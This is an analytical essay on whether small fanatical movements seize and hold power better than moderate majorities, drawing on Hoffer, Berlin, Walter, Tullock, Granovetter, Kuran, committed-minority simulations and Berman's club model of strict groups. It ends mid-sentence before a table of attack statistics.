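# How committed fanatical minorities seize and hold power

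## The claim that committed minorities beat moderate majorities

A committed minority is a group much smaller than the population it seeks to rule, whose members make great personal sacrifices for its cause. Several movements that began this way have taken over states. The Bolsheviks, a Marxist party tiny compared with the Russian peasantry, seized the capital in 1917. In Iran, Ayatollah Khomeini's followers pushed aside their partners in the 1979 revolution. The Taliban, an Islamist movement, took the Afghan capital in 1996 and again in 2021. Many writers have concluded from such cases that small fanatical movements can defeat larger, more moderate rivals because they organize better and use violence more readily while most people stand aside.

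Parts of this claim could be true while others are false. Fanatics might try to seize power more often than moderates do without being better at it, or might be better at it only where a state is already collapsing.

### Hoffer and Berlin

Eric Hoffer's *The True Believer* (1951) is one of the best-known statements of the claim. Hoffer, a self-educated American dockworker, wrote it with Nazism and Stalinism fresh in mind. He thought that most people belong to an inert middle, and that history is a game "played by the best and the worst over the heads of the majority". By the worst he meant failures, misfits and outcasts, who will risk their lives because they regard them as spoiled, and who long to lose themselves in a great common undertaking. In his view, a mass movement gets its strength from these dispositions to self-sacrifice and united action, and doctrine, propaganda, leadership and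 ruthlessness are tools for producing them.

Hoffer also tried to explain why moderates give way. In his account, long before the fanatics arrive, intellectuals (his "men of words") mock the established order until few people believe in it. Those who can live without a faith lose the convictions that might have made them resist, and they "yield to the new order without a fight". When the old order breaks down, the intellectuals become frightened and turn to generals and landowners for protection, while the fanatics are comfortable in the chaos. Hoffer supported this mainly with anecdotes and quotations. He said he was writing a book of thoughts and did not shy away from half-truths, so his claims are best read as hypotheses.

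Three decades later, Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas, made much the same point in an interview with the Mexican historian Enrique Krauze for Partisan Review (1983). Krauze asked why liberalism had failed in Russia. Berlin replied that it failed partly because the liberals' principles kept them from using the Bolsheviks' violent methods, and that the last two centuries had shown that a "hard minority often succeeds against a soft majority".

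Berlin qualified this claim by describing the conditions in Russia. The tsarist regime had lost all credibility and the war had drained its resources. The Russian middle class had no single ideology, and its progressive members hated the old regime but feared the young radicals. In such situations, he said, small minorities can decide the outcome. He did not think that outcome was inevitable in Russia or anywhere else. He thought the Nazis might have failed if the German Communists and Social Democrats had joined forces, and he blamed Moscow's orders for keeping them apart. In the same Partisan Review interview, he attributed the Bolshevik victory largely to Lenin personally, and doubted that Trotsky, Stalin and the others could have managed it without him. If he was right about Lenin's role, hardness alone was not enough even for the Bolsheviks, since Trotsky and Stalin were hard too.

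### The argument for a fanatical advantage

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a long essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops the claim in more detail, out of concern that a small fanatical group might one day control very powerful AI. Its definition of fanaticism has three marks:

- dogmatic certainty, both about facts and about right and wrong;
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", with hatred for the latter;
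- willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

Each mark comes in degrees, and the most dangerous fanaticism combines high levels of all three. The essay's example of a missing mark is a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs only as probabilities and could therefore still change his mind. People without the hatred have no motive for mass harm, and those who are not ready to use violence don't act on their hatred. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

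The argument that fanatics have an advantage has two parts. First, they attempt violent seizures of power more often, because they are certain of their utopia, despise democratic compromise and want total victory. Kind and moderate people seldom want to stage a coup. Second, fanatics are better at it. They work harder for the cause, some will die for it, and their common purpose helps them coordinate against opponents who are divided, unsure and looking after themselves. They will also use propaganda and terror that their opponents refuse to use.

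As evidence, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that most ideological fanatics who came to power did so through violent coups or revolutions. The examples are Lenin, Mao and the Iranian revolutionaries. Hitler is a partial exception, since he took office legally after a failed coup and then used terror to dismantle the republic. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only the fanatics who succeeded. Showing that fanatics are better at seizing power would require comparing the share of their attempts that succeeded with the share for everyone else.

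The claim is also partly circular. Readiness for violence is one of the three marks of a fanatic, so fanatics by definition use violence more readily than moderates. Whether violence helps them win is an empirical question, and the answer could be no, since terror also makes enemies. The essay is fairly cautious on this point. It acknowledges that ambition or perceived necessity can drive non-fanatics to coups too, concludes that fanatics might be only somewhat more likely to attempt them, and lists reasons to expect fanatics to lose in the long run. Its main concern is what fanatics do after they gain power.

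### Fanatical and extreme

In *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017), Barbara Walter, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, defined extremism as distance from majority opinion on an issue that matters in the society concerned. She wanted to compare rebel groups within the same war. Because all of them use violence, she could not use it to distinguish the Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that conquered parts of Syria and Iraq, from the more moderate Free Syrian Army.

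For the Muslim countries she studied, that issue was the role of Islam in public life. She took the majority position from Pew Research Center surveys, one of which covered 38,000 Muslims in 39 countries. Most respondents wanted both democracy and a prominent political role for Islam, and clear majorities rejected violence in the name of religion. In Iraq in 2013, for example, 91 percent said suicide bombing was not justified. By this measure, a party such as Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood, which accepted elections, counts as moderate, while Salafist groups, which reject democracy and read Islamic law narrowly, count as extreme.

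A group far from majority opinion has few natural supporters, so it ought to lose a contest for support. Walter argues that such a group can still win because many of the people who join or help it do not share its views. Some leaders adopt an extreme ideology because it helps them build a better army. Ordinary citizens may back the group because it looks likely to win, or because they expect its leaders to be less corrupt than the alternatives. She describes the early leadership of ISIS as a mix of religious zealots, disgruntled tribesmen and former members of Saddam Hussein's secular party. In her theory, true believers are still necessary because they fight hardest at the start and win the battles that attract everyone else.

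Fanaticism is a way of thinking, so a majority can be fanatical. Walter defines extremism by how a person's position compares with other people's, so an extreme movement may include many members who are not fanatics. By her definition, King would be an extremist on any question where most Americans disagreed with him.

A relative definition has another problem once a movement wins. J. M. Berger (2024), in *The Social Construction of Extremism*, observed that most definitions treat extremism as something on the fringe or opposed to authority, so a movement stops counting as extremist when it takes power, even if its beliefs and conduct stay the same. Berger instead defines extremism by its content, the belief that one's group can never succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Walter's definition partly avoids the problem, because a government can hold views that most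 of its subjects reject. But applying it requires knowing what the subjects think, which is often impossible in a dictatorship or a war. Walter had no polling data for Syria, one of her main cases.

### Taking power and keeping it

Seizing power means gaining control of the central government, and holding it means keeping that control against rivals, revolt and invasion. A movement can do well in a war without doing either. Walter suspected that her theory might extend beyond religious rebels. She mentioned five movements that held more radical ideas than their fellow citizens and competed successfully in their wars: the Shining Path in Peru, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, the Maoists in China, the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia. Only the Chinese Maoists took over a central government. The claim that committed minorities beat moderate majorities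 requires much more than outcompeting other rebels for recruits and territory.

Hoffer thought that seizing and holding power call for different people. Men of words prepare a movement, fanatics bring it into being and practical men of action consolidate it. He argued that fanatics cannot settle down after victory because hatred has become a habit. With no outside enemies left to destroy, they turn on each other or drive the movement to attempt the impossible. Hoffer believed that the Nazi movement would have survived if Hitler had died in the mid-1930s and someone like Goering had replaced him. Nobody can test that, but it is worth keeping his wider suggestion that the qualities that help a movement win may ruin it later.

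*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives some reason for doubt. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and it took foreign armies to remove the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s. In those cases at least, fanatical rule was hard to overthrow from within.

### Three rival explanations

A committed minority that takes power may have won because it was better organized. Walter identifies three problems that any rebel leader has to solve. Most people would rather let others fight and then share the benefits. Fighters out of their commander's sight may shirk or change sides. And supporters suspect that the rebels will become corrupt once they are in government. Walter argues that an extreme ideology can ease all three problems, for instance by promising rewards in the next life, which use none of the movement's resources, or by driving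 away the half-hearted. If organization explains the victory, the winner should have been more cohesive than its rivals before it won, and it should have beaten rivals who had the same opportunities and similar resources.

Another explanation is that the old state collapsed and the fanatics happened to be close enough to take power. Berlin's account of discredited tsarism and an exhausting war fits this explanation, as does Hoffer's account of a long erosion of belief in the existing order. If so, moderate movements should also win when states collapse, and equally committed fanatics should fail wherever the army and police remain loyal.

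Or the movement may have won because it offered what many people wanted. Hoffer insisted that the immediate result of a mass movement usually matches popular wishes, even though he also wrote of playing over the heads of the majority. The early Bolsheviks promised bread and land; Hitler promised work and an end to the Versailles treaty. Walter also allows for this explanation. Rebel leaders have to choose ideas that appeal to at least part of society, and most rebel groups in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yemen adopted political Islam because large majorities there favoured it. The Taliban attracted Afghans by protecting them from the arbitrary violence of warlords. Where this explanation holds, the movement should have had broad support before it seized power, and may not have been a minority.

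The three explanations are compatible, and most real victories probably involve some of each. Their relative importance affects when a disciplined sect is dangerous. A sect that can win mainly through organization is a threat even to a healthy state, but one that depends on the state collapsing hardly matters until the state is in trouble.

### Selection on winners

Most people have heard of the Bolsheviks, but few remember the many revolutionary sects that the police broke up or that splintered until they disappeared. Inferring the causes of success from successful groups alone can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows.

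Fanatical movements can outnumber moderate ones among the victors even when a fanatical movement is less likely to win. If a thousand fanatical movements and a hundred moderate ones formed over some period, and ten of the fanatical movements and five of the moderate ones took power, counting only the victors would make fanatics look twice as successful. But 5 percent of the moderate movements would have won, compared with 1 percent of the fanatical ones.

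Studying only the ten victors also can't show why they won. Suppose nine of them imposed strict discipline on their members. If 900 of the thousand fanatical movements did so, discipline made no difference, because the success rate was 1 percent both for strict movements (nine of 900) and for the others (one of 100). If only 100 of the thousand were strict, 9 percent of the strict movements won, compared with about 0.1 percent of the others, and discipline looks like an enormous advantage. The list of winners is identical in both cases, so judging whether discipline helped requires knowing how many of the losers were also strict.

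In a generally admiring review of Walter's article, Daniel Krcmaric (2018, *Article Review 95*) raised a related question about how we know that extremists have an advantage. He accepted that she had shown benefits in recruits and money, but argued that the drawbacks must be subtracted. American drone strikes decimated ISIS and al-Qaeda, especially their leaders, because those groups had adopted jihadist ideologies. A moderate group might have recruited less successfully but survived longer.

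*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. This figure, the essay's best known, is evidence of what fanatics do when they have power and opportunity, but it doesn't show how often they get them.

Case histories can show the order of events, including whether a movement was disciplined before it won and whether anyone was in a position to stop it and chose not to. Cases where a committed movement failed are as useful for this as the famous victories. Case histories cannot establish how many committed movements have failed, and there is no agreed way to decide when a small group becomes a movement.

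### Five questions for comparing cases

The rival explanations leave different traces, and the following questions look for them.

1. How many members and supporters were there? The count has to come from before the seizure, because victory attracts careerists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers a rough guess that only 5 to 25 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's more than 100 million members are true believers. Even for famous cases the number of the committed can be obscure: Berlin admitted that he did not know how many convinced fascists Italy had in 1922.

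2. How did the movement organize itself, and what did members give up? The answer means little without a look at the rivals, who may have been just as disciplined.

3. What did the majority and the rivals do? People who stayed at home, people who quietly approved and people who fought on opposite sides of a split opposition all leave a minority in charge, for quite different reasons.

4. Who inside the state, or abroad, helped or gave way? Hoffer noted that businessmen in Italy and Germany encouraged the Fascists and Nazis as a barrier against communism. Berlin thought that Britain and France could have discredited the Nazi leaders in 1936 by threatening to reoccupy the Rhineland, the German border region. A movement that needed such favours did not win by its own strength alone.

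5. What did violence achieve before and after the seizure? It can defeat an army, frighten voters or destroy former allies, and it can also fill the ranks. One member of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, whom Walter quotes, joined after the group began killing indiscriminately, because he wanted protection from it so that he could carry on with his business.

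## Why most people stay out of a struggle for power

People often do nothing to bring down a regime they hate, or to prevent a new one that would make them suffer. Staying at home can be the sensible choice even for someone who cares a great deal about the result. That alone could leave a committed minority facing little resistance from the majority.

### The arithmetic of joining a revolt

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a group wins something all its members enjoy, those who did nothing enjoy it too, so each member does best by leaving the effort to others. This free-riding is a particular problem in large groups because, as Olson put it, "no single individual's contribution makes a perceptible difference to the group as a whole". Another economist, Gordon Tullock, applied the argument to revolts in *The paradox of revolution*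 (1971).

Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, give a simplified version of Tullock's model. A revolt may be so strong that it wins anyway, so weak that it loses anyway, or so evenly matched with the government that one more rebel tips the balance. Joining changes the outcome only when the sides are evenly matched. Otherwise the rebel has run a risk for nothing. So a self-interested person joins only if

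(change in the chance of victory × value of victory) + private reward > cost,

where the private reward is anything that only participants receive.

Suppose a new government would be worth 10,000 units to someone, and her joining the struggle would raise the chance of victory by 0.0001. Her contribution is then worth 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 unit to her. If the risk of prison or injury is as bad for her as losing 100 units, she stays at home. Now suppose 10,000 people are in her position and their contributions simply add up. If they all joined, victory would be certain, and each would gain 10,000 units in return for a risk equivalent to losing 100. But because each decides alone, they all stay at home.

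Greater misery barely changes this. If the old regime were so bad that removing it was worth 100,000, joining would be worth 10, still far below the cost. Apolte (2016) reconstructed the theory in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship* and agreed with its central implication, that there is no consistent relation between how deprived a population is and how likely it is to overthrow its rulers.

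Private rewards matter much more. One kind comes from belief in the cause. In 1974 the economist Silver, extending Tullock's model, called it "psychic income" and included in it a sense of duty to class, country or God and a taste for conspiracy and adventure. If taking part is worth 150 to a believer for its own sake, the total is 151 and she joins, however little she affects the result.

The calculation also changes for someone who counts other people's gains. If she gave each of a million compatriots a hundredth of the weight she gives herself, victory would be worth about 100 million to her and joining would be worth 10,000. A public-spirited moderate can reason this way as easily as a fanatic, so the argument for staying at home applies mainly to people who consider only their own gains.

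Rewards for joining can also bring people in. In Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam, which Courtois and colleagues summarize, the communist-led Viet Minh and its religious rivals represented peasants in court against landlords and helped to reduce their rents, but only if the peasants joined. Other rewards depend on victory. A government post worth 1,000 is worth 50 to a recruit who gives the rebels a 5 percent chance of winning, and 500 once that chance rises to 50 percent. This would explain why opportunists join late. In *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution*, Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton (2023) argue that what individuals stood to gain or lose explains October 1917 better than the promise of a better society does.

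None of this explains who starts the movement. Somebody has to organize it and suffer repression before there are any rewards to hand out. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox and think most of the literature assumes it away. They point out that Lenin told young workers in Zurich in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution, which suggests he wasn't motivated by the prospect of a government post.

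People with a large psychic income are the obvious candidates to found a movement, though such people need not be fanatics. Committed people may have their clearest advantage at this stage. The political scientist Dennis Chong thought that zealots or moralists of some kind had to provide the early leadership of the American civil rights movement, but Courtois and colleagues object that he offered no data for this. Even a movement with such founders must stop later recruits from free-riding, and strict demands on members are one way to do so.

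Taken literally, this calculation predicts that far fewer people would join revolutions than actually do. Courtois and colleagues stress that successful revolutions have involved vast numbers of people, most of whom can't have expected to be paid.

### How intimidation works

The same arithmetic applies to people who would like to stop a violent movement. If joining the resistance is worth 1 to each of them, the movement can deter them without making resistance extremely dangerous. Suppose it kills one in a hundred of its open opponents, and each person counts death as a loss of 100,000. The expected loss from open opposition is then 1,000. Nearly everyone without a strong private reason to fight stays out, although 99 in 100 would have survived, and the movement seldom has to carry out its threat once people believe it.

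Violence can also turn bystanders into recruits. If the movement punishes neutrality with a loss of 150, joining at a net loss of 99 becomes the better option. Olson treated coercion as a negative incentive, but Courtois and colleagues note that researchers have studied it much less than rewards, and that no one has worked out when a movement should prefer coercion. This account of intimidation is therefore mostly deduced from the model.

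Intimidation should fail when staying at home is no safer than resisting. When a movement kills indiscriminately, bystanders have little safety left to lose by fighting back. They may also flee, or join the killers for protection, as the Boko Haram member Walter quotes did. For intimidation to work, the movement also has to know who is resisting, which is easier in a village or a workplace than in a large, anonymous city.

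A working state can usually threaten more people, and more credibly, than any sect can. Readiness for violence should therefore help a committed minority most when the police and the army have stopped obeying the government.

### Thresholds

The risk of joining in depends on how many others have already done so. The police can easily arrest a lone rioter but not everyone in a crowd of thousands. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) built a model on this fact in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

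Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still break the window, but nobody would join, and the riot would end with one participant.

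More generally, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share acting at time t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The crowd stops growing when r = F(r).

A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lunatic. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does. Most people may stay silent without consenting to what is happening, and a mass uprising may include few radicals.

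The model also shows how a few committed people can set off a much larger riot. If a second instigator replaces the most cautious person in the crowd where the riot failed to spread, two people act without waiting for anyone. That is enough for both people with threshold 2 to join, and the riot spreads to all 100. The second instigator has brought in 98 others without persuading any of them. But if everyone else had a threshold of 50 or more, forty committed people would riot alone.

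Outcomes probably depend less on one person than this example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model with people who sometimes act a little before or after their threshold. At one of the noise levels they used, someone with threshold 2 who sees one rioter still has about a 45 percent chance of joining, so the missing person makes little difference. They also found that chance alone can start a cascade in a large group with too few instigators. If they are right, a large population may not need fanatics to start a revolt, although fanatics may still be better placed to exploit one.

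### Indifference, fear and uncertainty

Someone deciding whether to join a revolt has to guess what other people think, and those people may be hiding their views. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) called this preference falsification. In his model, the political position a person takes in public depends on the rewards and punishments that others attach to it and on her discomfort at saying something she does not believe. As in Tullock's theory, she ignores her own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. But she holds out longer the more strongly she believes in her side, whereas the person in Tullock's theory changes sides as soon as the rewards favor it.

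A government that nearly everyone privately hates can therefore look secure. Each opponent sees a crowd of apparent supporters and keeps quiet, which makes the crowd look larger to everyone else. When a small shock leads a few people to speak out, others see that they are not alone, and support for the government collapses within weeks. Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. His main example was Iran's revolution of 1978–79. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious".

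Kuran's theory is hard to test, since an analyst can attribute almost any surprise to opinions that nobody could see. Kuran also left out prolonged civil wars and coups without popular participation. His theory explains how an old regime loses its support better than it explains which of its opponents takes over. It requires only a core of opponents around which a larger movement can form, and a small disciplined party could be that core without having caused the regime's collapse.

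People who look equally passive may have different reasons for staying out. Some do not care who governs. Others care but are afraid, and would act if the police disappeared. Still others would accept the danger if they knew that enough people agreed with them, so news of a large demonstration could move them even if the police were as dangerous as before. A secret ballot would reveal the views of the last two groups but show little about the indifferent, who have no strong views.

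The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that the Nazis, and the European communist parties after 1930, recruited among people whom the other parties had given up on as too apathetic. She also argued that democracy had depended on the silent toleration of these people, though democratic politicians assumed they did not matter. If Arendt was right, indifferent people are potential recruits for a fanatical movement as well as bystanders to it.

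### Revolts that moderates start

According to *The dynamics of revolutions* (Michaeli and Spiro, 2017), moderate liberals and moderate conservatives began the 2011 protests in Egypt, and President Mubarak's harshest critics, the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafists, joined last. Moderates or regime insiders also began many of the anti-communist revolutions in Eastern Europe. These cases do not fit the simple threshold model, in which the people who hate the regime most always act first.

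Michaeli and Spiro explain this with a model in which each person chooses how strongly to dissent by weighing the punishment against the discomfort of suppressing her own view. Moderates tend to dissent first when the regime punishes mild criticism lightly and severe criticism very harshly, and when people find even a small compromise of their beliefs painful.

For example, suppose the punishment equals the square of the distance between what a person says and the official line, and her discomfort equals the square root of the distance between what she says and what she believes. A moderate whose view is 0.5 from the official line would suffer a punishment of 0.25 for speaking her mind and discomfort of about 0.7 for staying silent, so she speaks. An extremist at distance 2 would suffer a punishment of 4 for full honesty and discomfort of about 1.4 for silence, so she says almost nothing.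 As the moderates' protests weaken the regime, punishments fall and the extremists begin to speak too. If the regime punishes mild and severe dissent almost equally, extremists speak first, as Michaeli and Spiro think Khomeini's followers did in Iran.

Moderates sometimes take the first risk in a revolt, but those who start one do not always end up in power. The Muslim Brotherhood joined the Egyptian protests late, and its candidate won the presidency the following year.

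### Simulations and experiments on committed minorities

Physicists and sociologists have tried to measure how large a committed minority must be to change everyone else's behaviour. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) simulated a population in which a few people are committed to opinion A and everyone else starts with opinion B. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener. If the listener doesn't yet hold that opinion, she adds it to her own. If she already holds it, she and the speaker both drop any other opinion. The committed speak by the same rules as everyone else but never change their minds.

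When the committed made up less than about 10 percent of the population, the time needed to convert everyone grew exponentially with the population's size, so in a large society it would effectively never happen. Above 10 percent, the time grew only with the logarithm of the population, so conversion was fast. In a finite population, a committed group of any size eventually wins, because everyone else can change their opinion and nobody is committed to the opposing opinion, B. Xie and colleagues wrote that their model suits situations where people lose little by changing their opinion, but few struggles for power are like that.

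Small changes to the rules shift the threshold considerably. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports a threshold of about 7 percent when only the listener updates. In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), where people talk in groups, one committed person out of 327 could convert everyone under some settings. In *Divide-and-rule policy in the Naming Game* (2023), several committed groups compete, and the share each needs depends on the size of the others.

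Seth Marvel of the University of Michigan and his co-authors built a similar model to study why moderate positions seldom prevail. Its population consists of people with extreme view A, people with the opposite view B, moderates, and zealots for A who never change their minds (Zyga, 2012, *Why moderate beliefs rarely prevail*). Once the zealots passed a critical share of the population, they quickly converted everyone.

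Marvel's team tried seven ways of helping the moderates, and only one increased their number without risking a collapse. That method moved people toward moderation through an influence outside their conversations, as a media campaign might. Making moderates more stubborn backfired beyond a certain point because it shrank the B camp, which competed with the zealots for converts. These results depend heavily on the basic model's assumption that a moderate speaker cannot convert anyone, so the weakness of moderates is partly built in. The researchers did not claim to have shown that real societies work this way.

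*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with real people that gave a higher threshold than Xie's simulation. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money when they matched and lost money when they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who made up 15 to 35 percent of the group and pushed a new name.

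The minority failed in all five groups where it made up 21 percent or less, and on average only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. It succeeded in all five groups where it made up 25 percent or more, and at least 72 percent of the others adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

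A committed quarter of a group can be enough to change the name the group uses, because people respond to their recent partners. If someone remembers twelve rounds and a quarter of her partners are committed on average, there is about a 1.4 percent chance that most of the partners she remembers were committed. When that happens, she switches to the new name, and her later partners meet one more person using it. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, shorter memories also lowered the threshold. They stressed that 25 percent is not a universal figure, and their ten small groups couldn't establish one.

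Later work has not settled on a number either. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports published estimates ranging from 3.5 to 40 percent, the lowest from research on protest campaigns. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) still treats 20 to 30 percent as typical, but stresses that the threshold depends on who meets whom and how much people remember.

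### From naming a face to governing a country

The naming experiment gives only limited support for claims about politics, though commentators quickly applied it there. MindBlog's *Tipping points in changing social conventions* (2018) introduced it with a question about the rapid rise of the Nazis, and Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* mentioned Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter. The experiment's participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they all gained once they agreed. In a struggle for power, people can lose their property or their lives, so they have good reason to fight back. Centola and colleagues simulated people with a bias toward the old convention and found that the minority had to be only slightly larger, but such a bias is much easier to overcome than an organized opponent with an army.

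A movement may also need less than 25 percent, because a government can fall when a few regiments change sides, whereas a convention changes when most people adopt it. The naming experiment gave everyone equal power, but in Kuran's model some people matter more than others, and he remarks that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. A movement with 1 percent of the population could win if that 1 percent included the garrison of the capital, and a movement with 30 percent could lose to a loyal army. It is more plausible that support can matter little up to a point and then a great deal, since this pattern appears in models with quite different rules, but we can't tell from it where that point lies in any particular country.

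A minority can also damage a political system without converting the majority to its beliefs. In the experiment reported in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, participants who saw others break a rule became much more likely to break it themselves, while seeing others obey had little effect. Simulations based on these results showed violations spreading through groups even when only a minority responded by going further. Breaking a rule in an experiment is very different from street fighting, but if something similar happens in politics, a violent party could erode its rivals' restraint.

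The same cascades can bring fanatics down. Kuran thought this was a major reason why revolutionary governments repress and indoctrinate even people who risked their lives for the revolution. Their leaders remember how quickly support for the old regime vanished and fear that any opposition they tolerate will become unstoppable. Repression hides discontent from the rulers as well as from the public, so the rulers can end up as badly informed as the government they replaced. On Kuran's account, sincere supporters hold out longest once a collapse begins, so a regime with many true believers in its army and police should be harder to bring down this way than one that relies on careerists.

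## How strict demands keep a group loyal

Some people who join a movement after its first believers will want its protection, its company or a share of its future power without doing much of the work. Many sects and militias respond to this free-riding by making membership unpleasant. They forbid ordinary pleasures, prescribe conspicuous clothes or demand years of unpaid service.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that strict demands can leave rational members better off. His theory is known as the club model, because economists use "club" for a group whose members jointly produce something they can withhold from outsiders. Belonging is worth more when members contribute more. A group often can't see who is contributing, but it can see who wears the required clothes and keeps the rules, and it can choose rules that half-hearted people find too burdensome.

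### A worked case

Suppose a mutual-aid group has 100 members, half of them committed. Each member receives help worth 10 times the committed share of the group, so everyone receives 5. Each committed member spends 2 on providing that help and nets 3, while a casual member contributes nothing and nets 5.

The group now adopts a strict dress code. This reduces a committed member's net benefit by 1, because she spends most of her time in the group anyway, and a casual member's by 11, because he has a good job and many friends outside. He would net 5 − 11 = −6 by staying, so he leaves. Only committed people remain, so the help is worth the full 10 and each of them nets 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. The dress code produces nothing useful in itself, but it raises each committed member's net benefit from 3 to 7. The casual members don't return, because they would still net 10 − 11 = −1.

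This works only if the rule burdens casual members far more than committed ones. If a hardship instead took 4 from everyone, the committed would be at −1 and leave, while the casual would be at 1 and stay. Hardship in itself does not help a group, and a badly chosen demand drives away its best members.

In this model, members can be committed without being fervent. In *Hamas, Taliban and the Jewish Underground* (2003), the economist Eli Berman simplifies the model so that members differ only in the wages they could earn elsewhere. People with poor prospects give up less when they spend time on the group's work, so they make better members, and a demanding initiation keeps out people who could earn more. On this reading, a strict sect may be selecting people with few better options.

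Berman also distinguishes prohibitions from sacrifices. A ban on driving on the Sabbath or on eating with outsiders makes life outside the group less enjoyable, so members spend more of their time inside it. The group has no power to tax outside activity, but such bans have a similar effect. In a sacrifice, members permanently give something up, such as an animal burned as an offering or years spent on study that leads to no job. This is a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted person would not do it.

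As evidence, Berman cites Iannaccone's finding that the Christian denominations with the most extreme demands also provided the most to their members. But strict churches may simply attract people who would be generous in any group. In a study published by Oxford University Press (2013), researchers tried to avoid this problem with a laboratory experiment that had no ideology, shared identity or close contact between members. Participants could join groups in which they earned a lower return on the money they kept for themselves. Free-riders tended to avoid these groups, and those who joined put more into the common fund, partly because they earned less on money they kept. So the mechanism can work without shared belief. It is harder to say whether it holds real sects together, because the participants did not have to give up a family or a career.

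### Guarding a road

A soup kitchen can still serve most of its soup if 95 percent of its volunteers turn up, but one person who takes a bribe can ruin a violent or secret operation for everyone involved. Berman starts from this difference when he extends the club model to militias.

His main example is a trade route with a series of checkpoints, where the guard at each one can rob a passing convoy. With 20 checkpoints and guards who are each 95 percent reliable, a convoy would get through only about 36 percent of the time, and merchants would stop sending convoys. If each guard were 99 percent reliable, a convoy would get through about 82 percent of the time.

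A loyal guard receives a share of what the group earns from the convoy, the satisfaction of doing his duty and continued access to the group's services. A guard who steals keeps the whole convoy and whatever he can earn outside, but the group cuts him off. If these things can simply be added up, he stays loyal as long as

(convoy's value ÷ number of guards) + duty and services > convoy's value + outside income.

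Suppose a convoy has 20 guards, and duty and services together are worth 120 to each. A guard who could earn 10 elsewhere stays loyal until the convoy is worth about 116, while one who could earn 40 steals anything worth more than about 84. Only a group that has screened out the second kind of guard can protect a convoy worth 100. If that group also runs clinics and schools that add 50 to the value of belonging, its limit rises from 116 to about 168.

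The same condition explains why weak states matter so much to such groups. When a government provides safety, schools and medical care to everyone, a deserter loses little by giving up the group's versions. Berman's model predicts that militias of this kind will be weaker where public services are good. Good organization and state collapse therefore partly overlap as explanations, because the group's screening and services are worth most when the state provides nothing.

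In the early 1990s, Afghan warlords made the road from Pakistan through Kandahar to Turkmenistan nearly unusable for trade. By the end of 1994 the Taliban were running it safely with a single toll, even though they had less fighting experience than the warlords. Berman's explanation is that many Taliban had spent years in religious schools that taught few marketable skills, so they had little to gain by deserting. Pakistani support helped too, but Pakistan had also backed another Afghan commander, Hekmatyar, who failed to take Kabul.

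The claim that those school years were a sacrifice is the argument's weak point. Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, concede that they could not confirm that young Afghans in the refugee camps had anything more productive to do. If these young people did not, attending a seminary was no evidence of their commitment, though it might still have made them loyal by leaving them with poor prospects.

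Berman applies the same reasoning to cruelty. A fighter who has terrorized a town can't expect its people to shelter him if he deserts. The Taliban enforced their rules more harshly in the conquered cities of Kabul and Herat than in Kandahar, and commanders reportedly implied to aid workers that they had to seclude women to control their own troops. This evidence is suggestive, but conquerors who merely despised the people of those cities would have behaved much the same way.

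The argument explains why doctrine alone is not enough for a movement to succeed. Berman (2009) pointed out in *Radical, Religious, and Violent* that many rebel groups share the Taliban's theology, yet most of them soon fall apart.

### Hamas, Hezbollah and their rivals

Berman and the political scientist David Laitin tested the extended model on terrorist attacks in Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon. The more valuable a target, the more the other side will pay an insider to betray the plan, so groups with loyal members should be able to attempt deadlier attacks. The researchers took the provision of social services as the sign of a strong club. The two groups that provided them were Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, and Hezbollah, the Shia movement in Lebanon.

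Between 1968 and 2006, these two groups killed an average of 5.4 people in each of 160 international attacks. The other groups averaged 2.3 deaths over 228 attacks. The gap was wider for suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003:

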